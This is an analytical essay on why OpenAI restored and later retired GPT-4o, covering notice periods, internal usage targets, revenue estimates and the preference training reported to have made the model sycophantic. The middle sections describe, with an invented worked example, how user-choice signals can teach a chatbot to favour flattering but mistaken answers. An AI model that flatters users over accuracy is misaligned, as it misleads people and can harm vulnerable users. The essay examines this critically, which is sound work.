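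OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT's default tone until the week it retired GPT-4o. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, three days before the retirement, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone", which was the opposite direction or nearly so. If OpenAI had believed that warmth kept people coming back, it would have had reason to delay the second change until the people losing GPT-4o had adjusted.

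The new models also lacked some of what people had liked about GPT-4o. Fortune reported in February that some of its users complained that GPT-5.2 did not connect with them as GPT-4o had, partly because of guardrails meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the old model. OpenAI had copied some of GPT-4o's warmth but tried to leave out the attachment, which was what those users valued most. Being able to adjust the model's enthusiasm with a slider did not replace it.

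### The retirement from ChatGPT

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave three reasons:

- The improvements to personality, creative work and customization were in place.
- Nearly all usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day (a figure that depends on who was able to choose it).
- Retiring old models would let OpenAI concentrate on the ones most people used.

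OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, although it had publicly criticized the model in August and Altman had called it unhealthy for minors in October.

OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, along with GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o in August, though large organizations kept GPT-5 for another six days. This was a whole generation of models, but OpenAI explained GPT-4o's retirement at greater length than the others. According to OpenAI's help page, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o within custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that organizations set up for particular tasks. They had it until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers.

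Fifteen days is hard to call "plenty of notice". After the August protests, an OpenAI executive told an interviewer that the company would retire models on a schedule, because at its size it had to give people some predictability. Developers got 91 days' notice before losing the ChatGPT version. OpenAI's API policy allows notice as short as two weeks only for preview models, which it advises businesses not to rely on.

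In OpenAI's defence, subscribers had known since August that the model's future depended on usage, and they had six months with it after the restoration. But OpenAI gave them two weeks' notice of the retirement, and by then it had known for at least ten weeks that the same version would leave the API in mid-February.

The announcement prompted more protests. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位) in October 2026, traces the campaign. Users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, and an older petition to keep GPT-4o passed 20,000 signatures. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February. Two weeks later, more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes.

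By then, some campaigners had stopped asking for the model's return to ChatGPT and wanted OpenAI to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow others to run it. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a public commitment not to delete them. QbitAI reported no response from OpenAI and called the August 2025 restoration the campaign's only victory.

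The two protests had different results, so protest alone cannot explain the restoration. In August, OpenAI removed the default model for everyone without notice, and the replacement did not work properly. In February, it removed an optional model used by a small group, with some notice, and the replacement worked and could be made friendlier. Any of these differences might explain why only the first protest succeeded. Having fewer users put fewer subscriptions at risk, but it also meant that fewer people still needed time to adapt.

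### Withdrawal from the API

In its January notice, OpenAI promised no changes to the API "at this time". The decision it announced did not affect the API, but developers were already due to lose the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o four days after it left ChatGPT. The API still offered dated snapshots, which are fixed copies of the model. The three main ones came from May, August and November 2024. Anyone attached to GPT-4o as it behaved in ChatGPT in 2025 could still use a model of that name through another company's app, but only an older version with a somewhat different character.

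OpenAI's pages confirm the dates news reports gave for these snapshots. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that the May 2024 snapshot, the first GPT-4o, would shut down on 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with it having shut down on schedule. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the August and November 2024 snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. The table compares these notice periods with those for ChatGPT, where people talk to the model directly.

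| What OpenAI withdrew | Notice | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (removal) | none | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (retirement) | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| May 2024 snapshot in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 (planned) | 30 |
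| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 (planned) | 90 |
| August and November 2024 snapshots in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available API models, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave three months' notice for the last two GPT-4o snapshots. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the discrepancy and found no reason for it in OpenAI's entry. The safety exception might apply, but OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the same date with the same notice, so a concern specific to GPT-4o is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

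### Did other models get the same treatment?

OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its launch and less than a month after retiring GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models meant to make up for the loss of GPT-4o. OpenAI's release notes show no return of GPT-5.1 in the following three months. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.5, which only paying users could still choose, for retirement on 27 June.

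QbitAI's history of the campaign mentions no protests over either model, but it is about GPT-4o, so smaller protests over other models could easily be missing from it. OpenAI's notes up to June 2026 show no reversal like the one in August 2025.

People also protest the removal of other models. Thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum in 2026 include pleas to keep GPT-4.1 until it has "a genuine behavioral replacement", to spare two speech models because "familiar voices matter", and to reconsider withdrawing an image model that a game's look depended on. The game's developer is unlikely to have wanted the image model for emotional validation. People can object to losing a model simply because they have built something around it or got used to it, and this probably explains some of the anger over GPT-4o.

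### The four explanations against the record

OpenAI might have restored GPT-4o to give people choice and time to adapt, to keep subscribers, to repair a bad launch, or to raise the rate at which users return. The table gives a judgement of how well each motive explains what the company did.

| What OpenAI did | Choice and time | Keeping subscribers | Repairing the launch | Raising return rates |
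|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored GPT-4o only to paying users | poorly | well | poorly | poorly |
| Promised it within about a day | well | well | well | partly |
| Let usage decide how long it stayed | well | well | well | well |
| Added no new safeguard at first | partly | well | well | well |
| Retired it after making successors warmer | well | well | partly | well |

Making GPT-4o's availability depend on its usage is consistent with several reasons for restoring it. Usage would fall as people adapted to the change or as GPT-5 improved, and a company concerned with subscriptions or return visits would track the same usage.

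The timing of the retirement is almost as ambiguous. OpenAI's stated reason, that people now had a warm alternative, fits with it having given them time to adapt. But a company afraid of cancellations would also build the alternative first, and one that wanted more return visits would put that warmth into its main model, where it would reach many more people. The repair explanation fits a little less well than the others, because Altman reported that the router was fixed by 8 August. It fits better if GPT-5's coldness also needed fixing.

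The speed of the restoration is weak evidence against the return-rate explanation. OpenAI could hardly have measured a fall in daily returns within a day of a staggered launch, and certainly not a fall in weekly returns, though it might have acted on earlier tests. An angry Reddit thread was enough for it to act on any of the other three motives. OpenAI probably left out safeguards because it acted so quickly. Their absence fits the motive of respecting users' choice slightly less well, because an adult choosing a model with known weaknesses would benefit from hearing about them.

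OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying users, which is the best evidence for choosing between the explanations. Free users had dealt with the same broken router, and they made up most of ChatGPT's audience, so a company trying to raise the overall rate at which users return should have wanted them to have GPT-4o most of all.

The other explanations could still hold if OpenAI was short of chips, and Altman did warn of a shortage that week. A shortage would explain why OpenAI could not give GPT-4o to everyone, but not why it chose subscribers. It could have given every user a few messages a day, or prioritized users who had long histories with the model. Instead it gave access to those who paid, as companies usually do when something is scarce, and in the same post it doubled subscribers' GPT-5 allowance.

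## What employees and internal memos say about usage targets

The argument that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to keep subscribers rests mainly on who got the model back. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published more direct evidence of the company's reasoning. Their articles quoted internal messages and drew on accounts from current and former employees to describe how OpenAI measured ChatGPT's use and trained GPT-4o. This reporting is good evidence that OpenAI set usage targets, but it includes almost nothing about the week in August 2025 when the company brought the model back.

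### How HH won

Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company began measuring its audience in early 2023. It hired a firm, which it later bought, to track ChatGPT use by the hour, day, week and month. He recalled that this was controversial because colleagues cared about impressive research demonstrations and asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

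By April 2025, return rates had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some users. Users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

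The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a candidate model and judge how it feels. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with validation.

OpenAI itself confirmed that users' reactions outweighed the doubts of staff. A week after the release, it wrote that some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but that it had launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The detail about users returning daily comes from four anonymous employees, though OpenAI includes "usage patterns" among the results it compares. The newsletter Interconnects paraphrased OpenAI's list as "engagement time" and thumbs up or down, but OpenAI's post did not mention time, and the Times did not report that anyone had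 compared time spent.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. That discussion may not have been included in the formal test results. If the employees are right, OpenAI released a model that its own specialists had called sycophantic, which is worse than overlooking vague concerns.

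HH won on both user preference and return rates, so its victory doesn't show how much return rates mattered on their own. A candidate that users liked less but returned to more would have been a better test. Return rates counted only among candidates that had passed other tests, but none of those tests measured sycophancy, so HH could not fail for being flattering. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

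When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to the March version, called GG internally, although Altman found GG too sycophantic as well. Reverting to an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some subscribers may have wanted GPT-4o back in August for those same abilities.

### The October Code Orange

In October 2025, two months after the restoration, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The Times also reported that he said the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

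The Wall Street Journal also reported an October code orange. Its article, reposted by the blogger Jonathan Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes executives pushing staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth after Google's Gemini app had briefly replaced it at the top of the app store. OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange that spring over sycophancy and put more people on the problem, so the term evidently means urgency on any subject.

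The Times paraphrased the remark about the safer version, so it's unclear whether Turley himself called it safer. He may have written only that the new model wasn't connecting with users, as any product manager might after an unpopular launch. If he did write that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, the head of ChatGPT was treating the effects of a safety improvement as part of a growth problem.

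The 5 per cent goal goes further than OpenAI's public statement that it pays attention to whether people return, because it has a number and a deadline. But it doesn't specify how to increase use. Suppose 1,000 people use ChatGPT each week, on three days each on average, which makes about 429 daily active users. To reach 450, OpenAI could attract 50 more people with the same habits, or get the existing 1,000 to use ChatGPT on an average of 3.15 days a week, which is about one extra day per person every seven weeks.

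A target for daily users gives a company little reason to deepen the attachment of its heaviest users, because someone who already talks to ChatGPT every day can't raise the count any further. The target does reward turning occasional users into daily ones, and either a model that validates people or a faster app might do that.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cited the Journal's finding that OpenAI also had a larger goal, one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and missed it. In a post that OpenAI pointed out to Axios for *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), Turley openly listed continued growth among the company's aims, along with making ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal".

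OpenAI was still reporting safety improvements in the month of the code orange. It said that changes to GPT-5 had led to a 65 per cent drop in the rate of answers that fell short of its rules on mental health.

### How millions of choices become a training signal

According to the Journal article that Low reposted, GPT-4o did so well with people largely because OpenAI had trained it on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Neither the Journal nor OpenAI has published the exact recipe, but training of this kind usually goes as follows:

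1. ChatGPT shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The Journal reported that this happened millions of times a day.
2. A second program, the scorer, learns from these choices to predict which of two answers people will pick, and gives each answer a score.
3. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to write answers that score highly.
4. Engineers pit the new version against the old one and record how often users prefer it. OpenAI called this figure the "win rate".

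OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for developers, describes a shorter method, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the kind people prefer. LUPO may have used either method or both.

A common formula for the second step turns scores into probabilities. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a user picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and rises towards 100 per cent as *a* − *b* grows.

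An invented example shows how a chatbot can learn flattery from users' choices. Suppose 55 out of 100 users pick an answer that opens with praise over the same answer without it, but only 52 out of 100 pick a correct answer over one with a subtle mistake, because most people who ask a question can't check the reply. The scorer will then add about 0.20 for praise and only about 0.08 for correctness. If the two effects add up, the flattering answer with the mistake outscores the plain, correct one by 0.12, and the scorer predicts that 53 out of 100 users will choose it. Training on these scores makes the chatbot more likely to write flattering answers that contain mistakes, even though no engineer asked for flattery and most users barely noticed it.

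A 55% to 45% split could easily be luck in 100 comparisons but not in a million, so a scorer with that much data can learn from a preference too slight for any individual user to notice in themselves.

OpenAI combines users' reactions with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For example, if the other signals score the plain answer 0.3 points higher and users' reactions score the flattering one 0.2 points higher, the plain answer wins when the weights are equal. If OpenAI doubles the weight on users' reactions, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. Something similar happened with HH, where OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

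Users also choose before they know how their choice will turn out. In its first account of the April update, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What LUPO did for GPT-4o

OpenAI had an early sign that users could strongly prefer a model that was not noticeably better at science or reasoning. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals had shown little improvement on internal tests of those skills. When OpenAI put one of them anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, it did far better than expected. This result doesn't measure the effect of flattery, because visitors may have liked clearer or friendlier answers.

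Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users. One person involved described the method as training a model "to copy the users", after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

LUPO rewarded answers that people preferred, so it is not evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on return visits or time spent in ChatGPT. Afterwards, OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards and celebrated it in staff meetings and on Slack. One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump".

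The Journal did not say how large that increase was or how OpenAI had separated it from the effects of other changes. When GPT-4o first appeared, free users also got new features, which would have attracted people regardless of the model's tone. The speaker contrasted the increase with a small, "statistically significant" one, which suggests that OpenAI had run a proper comparison, but the remark is weak evidence of how much of ChatGPT's growth came from LUPO.

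### The code red memo

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff another urgent message, a "code red" telling them to concentrate on ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising and the video generator Sora. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a shorter version of the Journal article, reports a notable instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

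Earlier reports of the memo had not mentioned user signals. AP, citing the Journal's first story, listed speed, reliability and personalization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which had its own source, reported that Altman called for a "surge" but did not say exactly which fixes should come first. The Journal's later article quotes him at more length, including "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Because it quotes him directly, it is better evidence of what he wrote, but each reporter had only part of the memo, or a source's memory of it, as the differences between the reports suggest.

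Altman's example was a ranking of answers people prefer, and the quoted passage contains no target for daily users or return rates. The reporters themselves connected his instruction with the training that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and wrote that he now hoped to get the benefits without the worst effects. Their reading is plausible, since OpenAI usually uses "user signals" to mean thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. But those signals also include complaints, and a company can use them better by giving them less weight on emotional subjects.

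Altman also wanted more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and facts about the user, and mirror the user's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates told the Journal that personalization may have worsened some people's mental health problems. OpenAI had noted in May that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI didn't deny that the memo existed. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussed it on stage, calling it "a way of forcing company focus" and saying that many businesses do the same (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from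 having too much influence. In these replies, OpenAI described safeguards but did not dispute the reports of LUPO and the daily-user dashboards.

The memo is strong evidence of general commercial pressure. The Journal warned that if rivals kept gaining, OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts. Yet Altman responded by delaying advertising, which would have brought in money, and putting the effort into the models everyone used. GPT-4o had no obvious part in this plan, and OpenAI retired it ten weeks later.

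### Internal reasons for retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI's public notice of GPT-4o's retirement cited better successors and low usage. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that officials said in internal meetings that OpenAI was retiring the model partly because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. They preferred to move people to safer alternatives. The article's sources were people briefed on the decision, who may have heard the reasons without taking part in the discussions.

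It is unclear why OpenAI left this out of its notice. It may have wanted to spare the feelings of users who loved the model. According to the article, staff expected some users to be upset and worked on how to announce the retirement respectfully. OpenAI may also have been cautious for legal reasons, since a judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users.

The article doesn't say when the meetings took place. If officials already thought in August that GPT-4o was hard to contain, they gave it back to subscribers despite that concern. If they came to think so over the following months, when OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations to other models, the restoration looks more like a mistake the company later corrected. Altman's public remarks clarify the timing a little. He said in the October livestream that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want",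 so he held that view at least three months before OpenAI announced the retirement.

People involved in training also told the Journal that GPT-4o had a reputation inside OpenAI for producing large jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI retired the model despite that reputation, but by then few people still selected it.

### Hitzig's resignation and the weight of the sources

Zoë Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI for two years on how to build and price its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, four days before GPT-4o's retirement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) linked her departure to the start of advertising in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

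Hitzig feared that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", as she thought had happened at Facebook. She did not object to advertising itself, because AI is expensive to run, but she proposed binding outside oversight of how the company uses people's conversations. Her essay doesn't discuss the restoration of GPT-4o.

In her essay, the former employee wrote that "it has been reported" that OpenAI optimizes for daily active users, "likely" by encouraging the model to flatter people. She was repeating press reports rather than describing something she had seen, and the part about flattery is her guess. Her judgement of the company's incentives is stronger evidence, since pricing was part of her job.

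Counting her essay as separate confirmation would count the newspapers' reporting twice. The Journal's February article isn't separate confirmation of the training account either, because it repeats what people had already told the paper. That leaves reporting by two newspapers, whose sources may overlap but whose business interests differ. The Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, while News Corp, which owns the Journal, licenses its content to the company. Both newspapers report that OpenAI relied on user feedback in training, watched usage closely, and pushed for growth in October. OpenAI's own account of the April update supports the claim about user feedback, and Turley spoke on the record about measuring usage.

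The anonymous employees may have been selective about what they passed on. They have reason to remember any warnings they gave about sycophancy as clear or, if they worked on GPT-4o, to remember its success as large. Neither newspaper published the memos in full, so we don't know what other goals accompanied the 5 per cent target.

### The missing record of August

No internal message or test result about the decision to restore GPT-4o appears to have become public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on more than 40 interviews and covered both the complaints about GPT-5's coldness and Altman's promises in October, but they did not describe the restoration. The Journal gave it a sentence or two in each of its articles and attributed it to user backlash, an explanation that required no inside information.

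The evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew is better. In March 2025 Altman and others received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. In June Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users. As early as 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had worried about lonely people using Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI thus had reason to expect risks from restoring GPT-4o, but this doesn't explain why it accepted them.

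OpenAI's choice of HH in April and its goal in October don't establish why it restored GPT-4o, because HH was the default model for everyone and the October goal concerned ChatGPT as a whole, whereas only paying customers got GPT-4o back. The reason may still have been similar. OpenAI chose HH partly because people came back to it, and it later worried that a cooler model wasn't connecting. It also had dashboards for daily users, which could have supplied the data to support such a decision.

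The reporting on usage targets slightly strengthens the case that return rates drove the restoration, because it shows that OpenAI cared about return rates and had acted on them before. It provides no direct evidence that subscriptions were the motive, since none of these accounts includes a forecast of cancellations in August.

Court cases have not yet supplied the missing evidence. Witnesses in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI spent much of their time on the company's founding years, and Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony. Lawsuits about harm to users are more likely to produce messages from August 2025. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), citing Reuters, counted eight states among those suing OpenAI by late October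 2026, and their lawyers can ask a court to order the company to hand over internal records.

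## What GPT-4o's users were worth to OpenAI

OpenAI has never published what it earned from people who used GPT-4o, so any estimate of the size of its commercial motive has to rely on public figures. The best of these is from January 2026, when OpenAI wrote that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

### From 0.1 per cent to dollars

OpenAI did not give the number of users behind this percentage, so press estimates differ by a factor of eight. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement*, a much weaker source, applied it to 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. If all of them paid $20 a month for Plus, the yearly revenue would be:

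- low estimate: 100,000 × $20 × 12 = $24 million
- high estimate: 800,000 × $20 × 12 = $192 million

Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025) reports a forecast that OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current income scaled up to a full year) would reach about $20 billion by the end of 2025. At that level, GPT-4o's remaining users would have brought in between 0.12 and 0.96 per cent of the revenue.

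The low estimate assumes 100 million daily users, which is slightly too low if the figure of 800 million weekly users is right. Every weekly user opens ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so 800 million weekly users means an average of at least 114 million a day. By late February, Search Engine Land reported more than 900 million weekly users, which implies at least 129 million a day and would raise the low estimate to about 129,000 people and $31 million.

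The high estimate probably counts too many people, because it applies a daily percentage to a weekly audience. But a daily count misses occasional users who didn't choose GPT-4o that day. If its users typically chose it two days a week, 129,000 daily users would mean about 450,000 weekly users, who would pay $108 million a year.

Some of them also paid more than $20. If one in ten had the $200 Pro plan, the average fee would be $38 a month and the range would rise to between $46 million and $365 million. Even the top of that range is under 2 per cent of $20 billion.

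The 0.1 per cent figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so 100,000 to 800,000 people would be between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent of them.

### Why January says little about August

In July 2025 GPT-4o was the default for everyone, and most people who used it had never chosen it. By January a newer model was the default, and only paying users could still select GPT-4o. The January figure leaves out people who liked GPT-4o in August but later settled for a warmer successor, and people who cancelled because OpenAI was sending their more emotional messages to other models.

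In the post that Willison (2025) copied on 8 August, Altman promised to watch usage but gave no figures for it. No count of cancellations appears to be public either. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman outlines ChatGPT fixes amid subscription cancellation warnings* (2025) reported threats to cancel without saying how many people made them or how many cancelled.

Subscription revenue is a better measure of how much OpenAI could have lost. About 35 million people, roughly 5 per cent of weekly users, paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, according to a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. At $20 a month, they would pay $8.4 billion a year. This is consistent with Beebom's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, That's 9% of World Population*, which put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at $13 billion that August and noted that most of the company's revenue came from consumer subscriptions.

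| Subscribers who leave | People | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350,000 | $84 million | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.75 million | $420 million | 3.2% |
| 10% | 3.5 million | $840 million | 6.5% |

These sums apply only if everyone who leaves stays away for a year. If they came back after three months, each 1 per cent who left would cost OpenAI $21 million.

ChatGPT subscriptions grew from about 35 million in July 2025 to more than 50 million in February 2026, so there was no lasting drop in subscriptions. The cheaper Go plan may account for part of that growth. Because OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, the growth doesn't show how many subscribers it would have lost by refusing.

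### What it cost to keep the model

Revenue overstates what OpenAI stood to lose, because the company would no longer pay to serve subscribers who left. ITWeb's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (2026) quotes an estimate by the research company Klover.ai that OpenAI kept 33 per cent of its 2025 revenue after the direct costs of providing its services, below its internal target of 46 per cent. At that margin, losing 1 per cent of subscribers would reduce revenue by about $84 million a year and gross profit by about $28 million. The estimate is rough at best, since Klover.ai also gives OpenAI's 2026 revenue as $13 billion, far less than the company was on course to earn.

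Klover.ai also warns that heavy users can cost more to serve than they pay. Someone who talked to GPT-4o for hours every evening may have been such a user, and OpenAI could have saved money by losing her. So the subscriptions worth protecting were those of people who liked GPT-4o and used it moderately.

OpenAI has not published the cost of running GPT-4o alongside GPT-5. It would have had to serve these subscribers with some model anyway, so the extra cost comes from dividing its chips between models. Each model needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and some sit idle at quieter times. If this wasted the equivalent of 100 servers (an invented figure) at $25 an hour each, it would cost about $22 million a year, nearly as much as the revenue in the low January estimate.

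The cost may have been lower, because OpenAI was also selling ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o to developers and could have shared chips between the two services. It withdrew that version from both within four days in February, which would make sense if running it for only one wasn't worthwhile. There is also a case for keeping old models in use. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), the computer scientist Jiaxuan You pointed out that sending some questions to older models gets more value from the money already spent on training them.

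Legal costs could easily exceed these sums. If each of the 13 consolidated lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users cost OpenAI $2 million in fees and damages, the $26 million total would exceed a year's revenue on the low estimate. But this calculation should include only harm that happened after the restoration, since OpenAI would have faced the older claims anyway. The damage to its reputation is also hard to estimate in dollars.

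In August, OpenAI had a large and uncertain number of subscriptions to protect, and the families' lawsuits had not yet begun. By January, few people still chose GPT-4o, and the lawsuits had accumulated. A company that cared only about money could therefore have restored the model in August and retired it six months later.

### Pressure beyond the subscription fee

Many subscribers who did not care about GPT-4o were also angry that week, over lost models and a router that failed on the first day. Goldman described a "product and trust crisis". Restoring GPT-4o was a quick way to show that OpenAI was listening, and it may have kept some customers who never selected the model again. Estimates based on GPT-4o's usage leave out the fees those customers paid.

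Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compared ChatGPT with Google Docs, whose team changes little because users hate change. It argued that OpenAI, with 700 million weekly users, would also have reason to move more slowly. That reason applies to any familiar feature, whether or not the feature validates users.

OpenAI also depends on investors. It took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and burned $2.5 billion, according to The Information. It was valued at roughly $300 billion in early 2025, according to ITWeb, or about 23 times the $13 billion of recurring revenue it had by August. If investors applied the same multiple to lost revenue, losing 1 per cent of subscribers would reduce the company's value by $1.9 billion. Investors would be unlikely to do this over a single bad week, but they might well if they saw that week as a sign that subscribers leave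 easily.

Subscriptions were central to what OpenAI was telling investors. Reuters reported that the company projected 8.5 per cent of weekly users would pay by 2030, up from about 5 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI reached that share early if the figures count the same kinds of customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a November 2026 investor presentation that listed about 100 million paying customers, also 8.5 per cent of weekly users. But IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) explains that a later OpenAI figure of more than 100 million includes business accounts, whereas the July 2025 figure covered only Plus and Pro.

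Unhappy customers could switch to rivals such as Google's Gemini, which had more than 450 million monthly users in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT was still growing quickly, adding about 200 million weekly users in the four months to July. Its growth slowed later, with roughly 100 million weekly users added between July and October and about the same number again by February.

The missed targets can't explain the restoration, because it happened before OpenAI missed them. Bloomberg described a goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which was still months away in August, and the missed sales targets were for months in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, feared OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. OpenAI's reply began,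 "This is ridiculous." ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, eight months after the target date.

OpenAI still needs outside money. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than the quarter's revenue. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that business customers now provide most of the company's revenue. A protest by individual subscribers would threaten a smaller share of that revenue today than in August 2025.

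### How advertising changes the sums

Plus subscribers pay the same price however much they use ChatGPT, but users who see ads bring in more money when they ask more questions that advertisers will pay to appear beside. The value of such a user to OpenAI is roughly the number of those questions, times the share that carry an ad, times the chance that the user clicks, times the price of a click.

Suppose a user asks 20 commercial questions a month, a quarter of the answers carry an advertisement, the user clicks on 2 per cent of those advertisements, and each click costs the advertiser $5. That user brings in 50 cents a month, or a dollar if they ask twice as many questions.

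OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, the month it retired GPT-4o. The business grew quickly:

- Within six weeks of the launch, its annualized revenue passed $100 million, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide As Advertising Revenue Hits $1 Billion*.
- By 31 August it had reached $1 billion, as OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).
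- In October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, up from 20,000 in late August, and it covered 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

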